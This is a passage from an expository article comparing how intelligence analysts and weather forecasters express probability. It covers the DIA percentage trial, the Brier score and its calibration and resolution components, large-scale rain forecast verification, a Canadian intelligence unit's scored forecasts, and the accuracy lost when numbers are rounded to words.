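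Analysts did not always follow official guidance, even when it was printed in the same document. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme explained at the front that likelihood and confidence differ. It then used "confidence" 19 times in the key judgements, where, as Friedman and Zeckhauser show, the word expressed likelihood. It never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgement. Directive 203 has not solved this problem. According to a research paper from National Intelligence University, most agencies agree on high, moderate and low confidence but disagree on the criteria, because the directive does not define the levels.

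These counts all predate the likelihood scale that ODNI adopted in 2015. For the years since, the former analyst who proposed a four-category scale in The Cipher Brief recalls that "a tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the official framework. The analyst found it cumbersome and says the best work is often a quick email or phone call to a customer, which leaves no time to choose among seven categories.

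This is one person's recollection, in an article that argues for replacing the scale. The same analyst says that colleagues frequently wrote "likely" and "unlikely", which are both official terms. Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, but if the recollection is accurate, a writer who used the word may never have consulted the table. Counting how often the official terms appear would not reveal this problem for readers.

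### The Defense Intelligence Agency tries percentages

In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, began putting percentages in some of its reports. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) gives the fullest account of this trial, based on declassified memoranda and interviews with two participants almost forty years later.

Readers of intelligence pressed for the trial. In 1973 Andrew Marshall, who chaired a National Security Council committee that represented these users, told the agency heads that their ways of communicating uncertainty were unsatisfactory. He enclosed a paper on alternatives, most of them quantitative. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth and his aide Anthony Cordesman continued the complaints. Cordesman wrote that analysts buried the limitations of their evidence in footnotes and failed to quantify their uncertainty. Ellsworth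 particularly disliked phrases such as "it is believed" and "hostilities possibly will".

Two DIA directors, Daniel Graham and Samuel Wilson, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could be more precise too. Graham, who left the post shortly before the trial, had worked under Kent, and Kent later recalled that DIA had printed his table inside the cover of its estimates while Graham was director. Wilson, who became director in May 1976, told Marchio that the trial was Graham's idea. CIA analysts were already experimenting with numbers. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, written by one of them, describes how they had used Bayes' rule since 1974 to estimate the chances of a North Vietnamese offensive, a Sino-Soviet war and an Arab-Israeli war.

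DIA analysts added two ratings to the text of selected reports, mainly short notices on current events. A percentage gave the probability that a judgement was valid, and a letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material, from A for high to C for low. An analyst who saw a 30 percent chance of a border clash and had moderate confidence in the sources would have added "30%" and "B". These ratings separated likelihood from the quality of the evidence decades before Directive 203 required it.

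At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers of the notices for their opinion, and 128 replied. The results appeared in 1976 in the Intelligence Community Staff's classified journal, *Review of National Intelligence*. A majority favoured the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgement and made briefings based on the reports more credible. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. They thought expressions of uncertainty were most useful in reports on current events, somewhat less useful in longer-range estimates, and least useful in basic reference material.

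Only 17 percent of the readers replied, and those who liked the idea may have been more willing to answer. The survey also measured approval rather than understanding. Readers trusted the judgements more, which is a mixed result because adding a percentage does not make a judgement more accurate. Several analysts in the trial had warned that percentages would suggest a precision that neither the data nor an analyst's "hunch" could justify.

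In July 1976 DIA nevertheless began giving percentages for all major judgements in the notices. It dropped the letters, which had been readers' only explicit sign of how good the sources were. It also arranged courses on assessing and expressing uncertainty, at its own school and at a CIA training centre. A CIA analyst who took a related statistics course there told Marchio that he found no support for applying any of it back at his office.

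The percentages continued until at least August 1977 and, according to the two participants, probably for another two years in some form. In 1978 one group of Pentagon customers still praised DIA's "quantitative confidence statements".

### Why the percentages disappeared

Marchio found no document that explains why DIA stopped using the percentages. He attributes the change mainly to the departure of their supporters. The National Security Council committee was abolished in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson retired that August. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had doubted in 1975 that quantifying uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". The dates are well documented, but Marchio inferred the causal link. If DIA did use the percentages until about 1979, it kept them for two years under Tighe despite his doubts.

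Another possible reason is that few readers missed the percentages. In April 1977 a CIA research centre published a study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence. Most seemed satisfied with words like "probably", though they admitted that such words meant different things to different people, and nobody mentioned the experiments with numerical scales as an example to follow. But the study was about national estimates, and DIA had used percentages mostly in its own notices, which some interviewees may never have seen.

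Don Mathis, a DIA analyst who wrote such notices, told Marchio that the percentages "did not always work well", partly because some analysts had too little training and partly because the agency did not consistently track whether their judgements were accurate. Without consistent records, nobody could check the analysts' calibration, and DIA could not answer the charge of false precision. This is one man's memory of the 1970s, but if he is right, choosing better words or numbers would not have fixed the problem.

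In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, a book published in spring 2026, Marchio argues that many analytical innovations of the 1970s disappeared, as the percentages did, and had to be rediscovered after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq War. Marchio led a rewrite of Directive 203 in 2014, so he is not a detached observer.

### Blame, habit and scoring

Kent suspected that vague phrases protect their authors, and "possible" certainly does, because a forecaster who calls a tornado possible cannot be wrong whether or not it comes. However, none of these studies measured fear of blame, and it explains some of the counts poorly. An analyst who mainly wanted to avoid blame would not write "will" six times in an estimate, since each of those statements could prove plainly false.

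Professional habit fits the records better. The National Hurricane Center, local offices and television stations differ in audience and expertise, but their tweets are nearly identical in this respect, and intelligence analysts used "will" at a similar rate for six decades. This regularity suggests shared conventions, though it doesn't show where they come from.

The meteorologist Jeff Haby advises forecasters to prefer descriptive words because many people associate percentages with gambling and guesswork, as one of Kent's deputies did. But Haby would use "scattered" for 40 to 60 percent, while the Weather Service uses it for 30 to 50, so his advice would add to the confusion over what the words mean. In intelligence, house style can apparently push analysts either towards certainty or away from it. Ralph Hitchens, an intelligence analyst for 20 years, commented on Sources and Methods that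 he and most of his colleagues felt obliged to give customers clear-cut judgements, even when the information was muddled. The analyst in The Cipher Brief had a manager who banned "hammer judgments" such as "leader x will win the election".

The way people judge forecasts can also reward analysts for sounding more certain than they are. Friedman and Zeckhauser criticise the popular idea that analysts should try to raise their "batting average", the share of their predictions that come true. They imagine an analyst in 2012 who sees a 60 percent chance that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will still be in power at the end of the year. If she predicts that he will stay, her expected score is 0.6 points. If she reports 60 and 40 percent instead, and earns 0.6 points if he stays and 0.4 if he goes, her expected score is only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

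The Brier score removes this incentive. It is a penalty, so lower is better. The analyst's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if she reports her actual estimate of 60 percent, and 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40 if she claims to be certain. Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument is a calculation, not an observation of analysts' behavior, and it applies only where someone scores the forecasts. To use the Brier score, an agency also needs a number for each forecast, so it cannot score one that is expressed only as "possible".

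## Checking weather forecasts against what happened

Weather services can apply the Brier score, which a meteorologist invented, to their rain forecasts. Their tweets about storms rarely contain a percentage, but their daily forecasts have given the chance of rain as a number for decades, and rain gauges soon show whether it rained. Meteorologists call the systematic comparison of forecasts with outcomes "verification".

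### The Brier score

By 1950, meteorologists had argued for over fifty years about how to grade forecasts. One objection was that grading tempted forecasters to cheat. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau explained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will do. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they believed.

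The modern Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a 70 percent forecast of rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50 percent every day scores 0.25. Brier's original version also counted the error in the probability of dry weather, so it ran from 0 to 2. Scores from older papers therefore have to be halved before they can be compared with recent ones.

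Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but states f. The penalty she should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

She can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on what she believes about the weather. The other term is zero when she states exactly what she believes, and it grows as her forecast moves away from that belief in either direction. If she believes the chance is 30 percent and says so, she expects a penalty of 0.21. Saying 50 percent would raise it to 0.25, and saying 0 percent would raise it to 0.30. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if, as here, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe.

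The "batting average" that Friedman and Zeckhauser criticised is not a proper scoring rule, because it rewards forecasters for sounding certain. Scoring forecasts by their error without squaring it would have the same effect. A forecaster who thought the chance of rain was below one half would then get the best score on average by forecasting a 0% chance.

A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their scores. A forecaster who worries more about complaints over unexpected rain than about her average score will still overstate the chance of rain.

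### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score combines several aspects of forecast quality, so a forecaster can't tell from the score alone which one she needs to improve. Suppose she makes 100 forecasts using only two probabilities.

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

It rained on 40 of the 100 days, so the base rate is 40 percent. On the 20 percent days, her penalties add up to 10 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04 = 8. On the 70 percent days, they add up to 30 × 0.09 + 20 × 0.49 = 12.5. The total is 20.5, and dividing it by 100 days gives a Brier score of 0.205.

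To split this number, call the stated probability in each group f, the observed frequency in that group o, and the base rate b. The algebra that showed the score to be proper also works for a group of days, with o in place of p. The average penalty within a group is therefore o(1 − o) + (f − o)². Averaged over all the days, o(1 − o) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)², because the group frequencies themselves average out to the base rate. Putting the pieces together gives

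Brier score = b(1 − b) + average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)²

Here b(1 − b) is the uncertainty, which measures how hard the weather was to predict for someone who knew only the base rate. It is largest when half the days are wet. The average of (f − o)² is the calibration error. The average of (o − b)² is the resolution, which measures how well the forecaster sorted the days into groups with different proportions of wet days. Higher resolution improves the score by lowering it.

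In the example, the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The 20 percent forecasts were exactly right and the 70 percent forecasts were 10 points too high, so the calibration error is half of 0.1², or 0.005. The observed frequency in each group was 20 points from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 0.24 + 0.005 − 0.04 = 0.205, as before.

If the forecaster had said 40 percent every day, her calibration would have been perfect, because it rained on 40 percent of the days. But her forecasts would not have helped a roofer, or anyone else who needs a dry day, choose between Tuesday and Wednesday. Her resolution would have been zero and her Brier score 0.24, which is worse than the 0.205 she actually scored, even with her calibration error. Meteorologists often report the improvement over the base rate as a percentage, called a skill score. Hers is 1 − 0.205/0.24, or about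 15 percent. A negative skill score means that people would have done better with the base rate.

Readers can correct for poor calibration, but not for a failure to distinguish wet days from dry ones. If it rained on 60 percent of the days given a "70 percent" forecast, a reader can treat each "70 percent" as 60 percent. Even if a forecaster was certain and wrong every day, a reader who noticed could reverse her forecasts and be right every day. But if she said 40 percent every day, her forecasts would give the reader no way to tell which days were more likely to be wet.

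Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, gives an example from aviation in which two forecasters estimated the chance of ice forming on aircraft near large US cities. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead averaged 52 percent, which matched how often icing occurred. Their forecasts for the next 1 to 8 hours averaged 46 percent, but icing occurred only 35 percent of the time. The short-range forecasts were still better at distinguishing cases with icing from cases without it. They averaged 66 percent when icing followed and 37 percent when it did not, compared with 59 and 45 percent for the outlooks. An airline that knew the short-range forecasts were too high on average could correct for this and would be better off using them.

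### The reliability diagram

Meteorologists usually show calibration in a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability, the vertical axis shows the observed frequency, and a diagonal line marks perfect calibration. In the example, the point for the forecaster's 20 percent forecasts lies on the diagonal, but the point for her 70 percent forecasts lies 10 percentage points below it, because it rained only 60 percent of the time.

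Many diagrams also have a horizontal line at the base rate, here 40 percent. If all the points were on that line, the frequency of rain would be the same whatever the forecaster said. A third line runs halfway between the horizontal and the diagonal, and forecasts on it are no better than always forecasting the base rate. At 70 percent this halfway line is at 55, so the forecaster's point at 60 is above it, and her 70 percent forecasts were better than the base rate. Bars or shading show how often she used each number, since a point based on only three forecasts is weak evidence.

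Her 10-point error might be luck. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, draw a band around the diagonal that should contain 99 percent of the results from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. For 50 forecasts of 70 percent, the band runs from about 53 to 87 percent, so rain on 30 of the 50 days doesn't prove bad calibration. For 5,000 forecasts, the band would run from about 68 to 72 percent, and rain on 60 percent of the days would be strong evidence of bad calibration.

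### The early trials and the national programme

The Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued rain probabilities for the Pecos Valley as early as 1920. The early results were not always good. Brier's article includes a check of 85 experimental forecasts, divided into five groups by stated probability. It rained no more than half the time in any group, including the one for probabilities from 80 to 100 percent. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He also reported that some of the criticism of his score came from disillusionment, because using it had revealed how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

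According to *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975), the Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, began issuing the first regular public forecasts of precipitation probability in 1955. The government's offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco followed in 1956 and 1957.

The Philadelphia office ran a two-year trial from February 1963. Stallard explains in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that some forecasters had used "chance" for a 50 percent probability and others for less than 20 percent. In the trial, the forecaster on duty assigned probabilities by judgement, and these were checked against the rain gauge at the airport. The forecasters made 1,462 forecasts for the period 12 to 24 hours after the weather maps. For each probability they used up to 80 percent, the frequency of rain was within 3 percentage points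 of the forecast. For example, it rained after 37 of the 61 forecasts of 60 percent and after 28 of the 35 forecasts of 80 percent.

| Hours after the weather maps | Average forecast | Frequency of rain | Improvement over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–24 | 18% | 18% | 41% |
| 24–36 | 16% | 18% | 33% |
| 36–48 | 16% | 18% | 5% |

The forecasters' resolution fell much faster than their calibration as they forecast further ahead. Stallard concluded that beyond 36 hours the average forecaster could not reliably distinguish neighbouring probabilities above 40 percent, and recommended coarser steps in that range. He also warned that forecasting near the average every day is an easy way to be well calibrated but "would serve very little purpose".

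The national programme began in 1965, and both forecasters and the public resisted it at first. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, and Robert Winkler, a statistician, spent much of the following decade testing how well forecasters could use probabilities. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes three trials at working forecast offices.

In St. Louis, 14 forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Winkler and Murphy found that the forecasts for single gauges were quite reliable, but those for the whole area were much too low. Rain at any gauge is also rain in the area, so the chance for the area must be at least as high as the chance at the gauge most likely to get rain, and is normally higher. The forecasters gave the area the same chance as that gauge in 89 percent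 of cases and a lower chance in 8 percent.

In Denver, four forecasters used ranges to predict the day's highest or lowest temperature. Two of them chose ranges that they thought had a 50 or 75 percent chance of containing the temperature, and these ranges contained it 45 and 73 percent of the time. The other two were given ranges of fixed width and estimated the probability that the temperature would fall inside them. Their estimates averaged 60 and 80 percent, but the temperature fell inside only 46 and 66 percent of the time. This suggests that the form of the question affects calibration, although with two people in each group, the difference could just as well be due to the forecasters themselves.

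Murphy and Winkler asked 15 forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle for the chance of rain before and after they saw a probability calculated by computer. Seeing it slightly improved the forecasters' scores in Great Falls, where the computer had done better than they had, and slightly worsened them in Seattle, where it had done worse. The forecasters saw the computer's figure only after they had used all their other information, so this design probably understates its influence.

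Murphy and Winkler concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature.

### Nearly 13 million forecasts

In the largest of these checks, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) collected rain probabilities from three public websites every evening from November 2008 to October 2010. They compared 12.8 million forecasts with measurements at 734 weather stations across the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii.

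Of the three providers, the National Weather Service forecast up to three days ahead, The Weather Channel up to nine, and CustomWeather, a company that sells forecasts to businesses, up to 14. The table gives their skill scores for October to March.

| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 40.9% | 36.9% | 40.5% |
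| 3 | 32.9% | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| 6 | – | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| 8 | – | −4.1% | −12.4% |

Scores for the first three days were lower in summer. CustomWeather forecast rain over 24 hours and the others over 12, so its figures are not strictly comparable with theirs. The Weather Channel was at a small disadvantage in the west, where its forecasts were made up to three hours further ahead. But the Weather Service still did better in the northeast, where both predicted the same hours. Bickel and colleagues concluded that The Weather Channel was not adding skill to the forecasts the government already published for free.

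Most of the skill, and most of the difference between regions, came from resolution. For the Weather Service, resolution was about ten times as large as the calibration error. Even so, many of the forecasts failed the calibration test. Of the Weather Service's one-day forecasts for the summer half of the year, only those of 10 and 90 percent fell inside the 99 percent band, though those of 20 and 30 percent came very close. Forecasts of 40 to 80 percent were about 5 points too low.

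That verdict is milder than it seems, because with hundreds of thousands of forecasts the band is so narrow that it excludes errors few people would notice. It is also narrower than it should be, because Bickel and colleagues treated the forecasts as independent, and a single storm can bring rain to dozens of stations. The Weather Service's website also left out probabilities of 0 percent and usually those of 10 percent. Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero, as most readers would have, which makes the forecast chance of rain look lower than it was. This may explain part of the gap in summer forecasts made three days ahead, which averaged 16 percent, while it rained 22 percent of the time.

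The Weather Channel had larger errors. When it gave a 70 percent chance of rain, it rained 84 percent of the time, more often than after its one-day forecasts of 80 percent. Bickel and colleagues point out that somebody planning a picnic may not care about the difference between 70 and 84 percent, but a power company might.

Some of these errors resulted from policy. Bickel and Kim had already examined 169,000 forecasts from The Weather Channel for 42 places between 2004 and 2006. Of the 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, 4,082 gave a 60 percent chance of rain and only 95 gave 50 percent. The company deliberately avoided 50 percent because it believed people would read it as an admission of ignorance. That worry has some basis, since the IPCC warns its authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. But it rained on only about one day in five, so a 50 percent chance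 was more than double the usual risk and therefore useful information. Moving such days to 60 percent to avoid a misreading made the forecasts worse.

Bickel and Kim traced another error to software. When The Weather Channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5 percent of the time. Its forecasters edited the description rather than the probability, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probability to match. The program apparently treated all probabilities below 30 percent as "dry" and hardly distinguished between them. If this explanation is right, the forecasters' judgement may have been fine, and the error arose when the software turned their words back into numbers.

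CustomWeather gave its probabilities to the nearest percentage point, and in most cases it rained more often after a forecast of, say, 34 percent than after one of 33 percent. Bickel and colleagues considered this perhaps their most interesting finding. It shows that some forecasts contain much finer distinctions than any official list of seven terms can express, even if such numbers sound like the "bogus precision" that Kent's poets complained about. The finding is about the order of the forecasts, not their calibration, and CustomWeather's one-day forecasts were clearly too low. The result also doesn't show that a human forecaster or an intelligence analyst could make such fine distinctions.

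### Recent checks

The National Hurricane Center publishes a full verification of its forecasts every year, including its probabilities that a weather disturbance will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that the two-day probabilities for the 2025 season were generally well calibrated in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. The seven-day probabilities were somewhat too low in both basins, though in the Atlantic mainly at the lower end of the scale. In a preview, the centre also reported that storms formed more often than forecast after some of the high two-day probabilities. These results cover one season with 13 named Atlantic storms, and the centre issues many forecasts for the same disturbance, so chance could account for some of the errors.

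In 2025 the centre also used AI models in its daily work for the first time. For the first three days, the average of Google DeepMind's forecasts predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecast. That comparison doesn't show how well calibrated the AI models' probabilities are.

The Weather Prediction Center, another branch of the Weather Service, posts monthly Brier scores for its probabilities of rain three to seven days ahead, next to those of a statistical model. Since Bickel and colleagues collected their data, local offices have switched to starting their forecasts from the National Blend of Models, which combines many computer models into one set of forecasts and probabilities. Version 5.0 went into operation on 5 May 2026, according to the Meteorological Development Laboratory's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026).

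According to the National Weather Service (2026), the blend calibrates each model by comparing its recent forecasts with what happened, and then combines the corrected forecasts. For rain it uses quantile mapping. If a model has predicted more than 5 millimetres on one day in ten, but more than 3 millimetres actually fell on one day in ten, the system changes a prediction of 5 millimetres to 3. The National Weather Service (2025) announced that the new version would stop giving every model the same weight when it calculates the chance of rain. Manikin and Rudack (2025), in *NBMv5.0 Overview*, explain that the weights depend on how fine a model's grid is and how many separate runs it contributes. They give no reliability figures for rain, so the overview does not show how closely the forecast percentages match how often it rains.

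### What makes rain forecasts well calibrated

Rain forecasters face many similar events, learn the outcome quickly and clearly, work for organisations that score forecasts routinely, and receive guidance from computer models. Since these advantages usually come together, we can't tell from a good record alone which of them matters. Cases where forecasters have some of the advantages but not others are more informative.

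Seeing frequent, clear outcomes is evidently not enough to make forecasts accurate. Brier's colleagues saw every day whether it had rained, yet their most confident forecasts were still far too high. The Weather Channel had the same daily feedback, but its 20 percent forecasts remained badly wrong for the 14 months that Bickel and Kim studied. A forecaster who says 20 percent and then sees a dry day has no reason to suspect a mistake. The error shows only when somebody collects all the 20 percent forecasts and counts the wet days.

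Good calibration also seems to be specific to the question being forecast rather than a general skill of the forecaster. The St. Louis forecasters were reliable about rain at a gauge, which they forecast every day, but unreliable about rain somewhere in the same city, which they did not forecast daily. They may have lacked practice with the second question, or they may have misunderstood it. Winkler and Murphy describe a survey of almost 700 forecasters in which only 40 percent preferred the official definition of a rain probability, and 36 percent wanted it to mean the chance of rain anywhere in the area.

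Computer models improve calibration less than one might expect. The Philadelphia forecasters were well calibrated in the 1960s using their own judgement, and in Great Falls and Seattle a computed probability barely changed the scores. Uncorrected computer output can be very poor. The Weather Channel's staff rarely adjusted the computer's forecasts for more than six days ahead, and those were the ones that did worse than simply forecasting the base rate. CustomWeather's forecasts also got much worse at that range. Its founder told Bickel and colleagues that the data for those days contained no usable probabilities, so the company had derived its own from predicted rainfall.

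Weather models have probably improved resolution much more than calibration. In Philadelphia, forecasts for 36 to 48 hours ahead beat the base rate by 5 percent. In 2008–2010, the Weather Service's forecasts for the northeast, made about as far ahead, beat it by 43 percent in winter and 32 percent in summer. This compares one city with a whole region, and observations also improved over those decades, but the difference is large. Calibration had much less room to improve, because the Philadelphia forecasters' probabilities already closely matched the observed frequencies.

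The best-supported cause of good calibration is comparing forecast probabilities with outcomes and then correcting the forecasts. When a computer makes the correction, it is almost mathematically certain to improve calibration. If it has rained after 60 percent of the "70 percent" forecasts, changing future "70 percent" forecasts to 60 percent removes the error, as long as the weather and the forecasting method stay much the same.

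It is less certain whether people correct themselves as well when they see their scores. Stallard calculated monthly scores in Philadelphia but doesn't report whether the forecasters adjusted to them. There is some evidence from laboratory training that people do adjust. In one programme, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and saw a summary of their calibration after every session. They improved, almost entirely after the first summary. They had probably learned to move their numbers up or down rather than to judge the questions better. But they were answering quiz questions, and other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much such feedback helps forecasters.

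Correcting forecasts requires a large number of similar events. With too few, nobody can tell a real error from luck, and a computer will correct for chance results as if they were real errors. The developers of the new National Blend of Models had this problem when they first calibrated its snowfall probabilities on a winter with little snow in the eastern United States. They had to redo the calibration after the next winter.

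## Checking intelligence forecasts against what happened

Intelligence agencies could in principle check their forecasts as weather services do, by collecting all the "70 percent" judgements and counting how many came true. But they seldom have the data to do this, because many judgements contain no number and similar events are rare. Outcomes are also slow to arrive, and even then experts can disagree about whether a ceasefire has collapsed or the two sides have merely violated it a few times.

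Warnings are especially hard to score because governments act on them. Suppose analysts correctly see a 70 percent chance of an attack on a border post, and reinforcing the post would cut the chance to 20 percent. If the government reinforces the post after every such warning, attacks will follow only about 20 percent of the "70 percent" warnings. The analysts will look badly overconfident, even though their estimates were correct when they made them.

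Some researchers have tried to score vague reports by asking other people to turn the wording into probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had analysts read forecasts from intelligence reports and give the probability each one implied. The psychologist David Mandel objected in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that these probabilities correlated strongly with the analysts' own forecasts of the same events. The analysts may have read their own opinions into the vague wording, which Heuer called "empty shells", and if so, we can learn little about the reports from the scores.

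Most agencies don't track their accuracy at all, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

### A Canadian unit that kept score

Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. In internal versions of reports, his analysts put one of nine probabilities, from 0/10 to 10/10, beside their forecasts, and they removed these numbers from the finished reports. In one draft, they called it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

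Canadian analysts were reluctant to communicate probabilities as numbers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, summarises the reasons Barnes gave in a later article. The analysts thought a figure was hard to calculate when the uncertainty came from a lack of knowledge, and they worried that numbers would mislead. The division kept the numbers internal, which dealt with the second worry. The numbers also reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean, as Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options. The division therefore had the kind of record that DIA apparently failed to keep when it tried percentages in the 1970s, but the division's readers still had to interpret "very unlikely" for themselves.

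*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts' reports contained 3,881 judgements, but Mandel and Barnes could score only about two in five. A quarter of the judgements explained past or current events, and 15 percent were conditional, such as "if X happens, then Y is likely". Of the other 2,315, 16 percent had no numerical probability because the analyst had used a word like "could" or "might". A fifth of the rest had no clear outcome, and a few more exclusions left 1,514 forecasts. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts they both examined.

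Of these, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The Brier score breaks down into uncertainty, calibration error and resolution (which Mandel and Barnes call discrimination):

0.240 + 0.016 − 0.182 = 0.074

The analysts' forecasts were 69 percent better than always forecasting the base rate, while the National Weather Service's one-day winter forecasts were 47 percent better. The analysts may have scored higher only because their questions were easier. Countries rarely start wars, for example, so a forecast that a country won't start one in the next six months will usually be right.

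The uncertainty of 0.240 is close to its maximum of 0.25, so the analysts could not have scored well by always predicting that nothing would happen. But this doesn't prove that the questions were hard, because the wording of each forecast determined what counted as an event. If an analyst predicted that two groups would *not* form an alliance, and they didn't, Mandel and Barnes counted that as an event that occurred.

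Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked for signs that easy topics explained the good results and found none. Among the 2,013 forecasts they could score in a larger set of reports, the key judgements were as accurate as the rest. This only partly answers the objection that the forecasts were easy, because important judgements can also be easy to make.

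The exclusions made the 2014 results look somewhat better. When Mandel and Barnes counted each "could" or "might" as 50 percent, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still good.

### Too cautious, and how to correct it

The Canadian analysts were underconfident. On average, their probabilities were 7.6 percentage points too close to 50 percent. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. But the analysts weren't simply hedging, since they seldom chose a probability between 40 and 60 percent.

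Because most of the errors were in the same direction, Mandel and Barnes could correct them afterwards. They raised the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2, the exponent that worked best on these data. A forecast of 75 percent, for example, has odds of 3 to 1, which became about 11 to 1, or 92 percent. They then moved each result to the nearest value on the division's scale, so 60 percent became 75, 75 became 90, and 90 became 100. The typical distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

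Mandel and Barnes chose the correction and tested it on the same forecasts, so it would probably help new forecasts less. Changing 90 percent to 100 is also risky, because a forecast of 100 percent that turns out wrong gets the worst possible score. They add that policymakers may already have learned to read the division's forecasts as stronger than they sound. If so, the division would have to tell policymakers about the change to keep them from correcting the forecasts a second time.

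### What rounding a forecast costs

Replacing a number with a word loses some accuracy even if the reader understands the word perfectly. If a calibrated forecaster believes an event has probability p and the reader takes the word to mean q, the expected Brier score rises by (p − q)².

If a forecaster believes 78 percent and writes "likely", a reader who knows Directive 203 can infer a range of 55 to 80 percent, with a midpoint of 67.5. Using the midpoint instead of the exact number adds 0.105², or about 0.011, to the reader's expected squared error of 0.172. For a belief of 70 percent, which is closer to the midpoint, the increase is only about 0.0006. If beliefs are spread evenly across a category of width w, the average increase is w²/12, so doubling the width makes it four times as large.

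*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss in real forecasts. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. From 2011 to 2015, volunteers estimated the percentage chance of events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The analysis covered 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

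Friedman and colleagues moved each forecast to the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. They did this with the official US scale, with seven equal categories, with three categories (like low, moderate and high confidence) and with two. The two-category version represents verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is more likely true than false. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average. "Superforecasters" are people the project ranked in the top 2 percent in any year.

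| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Official US scale | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most, but the average percentages make their losses look larger than they were. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding this forecast to 3 percent, the midpoint of the lowest official category, raises the score to 0.0009, which is nine times as large but still tiny. A few cases like this can raise the average percentage loss a lot. The median loss for superforecasters on the official scale was 1.7 percent.

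### Do numbers give false precision?

Rounding the tournament forecasts generally made them worse, so the finer distinctions, such as between 70 and 78 percent, contained information. For these forecasts, that counts against the argument, made by both Kent's poets and PHIA, that numbers suggest more precision than an analyst's judgement can support. If the distinctions had been noise, rounding would have done no harm, and might even have helped by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

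The results also count against the proposal in The Cipher Brief to cut the American scale from seven categories to four so that analysts don't "split hairs". For 42 percent of the questions, even seven equal categories measurably reduced accuracy. Using three equal categories reduced accuracy by about 12 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for the seven official ones.

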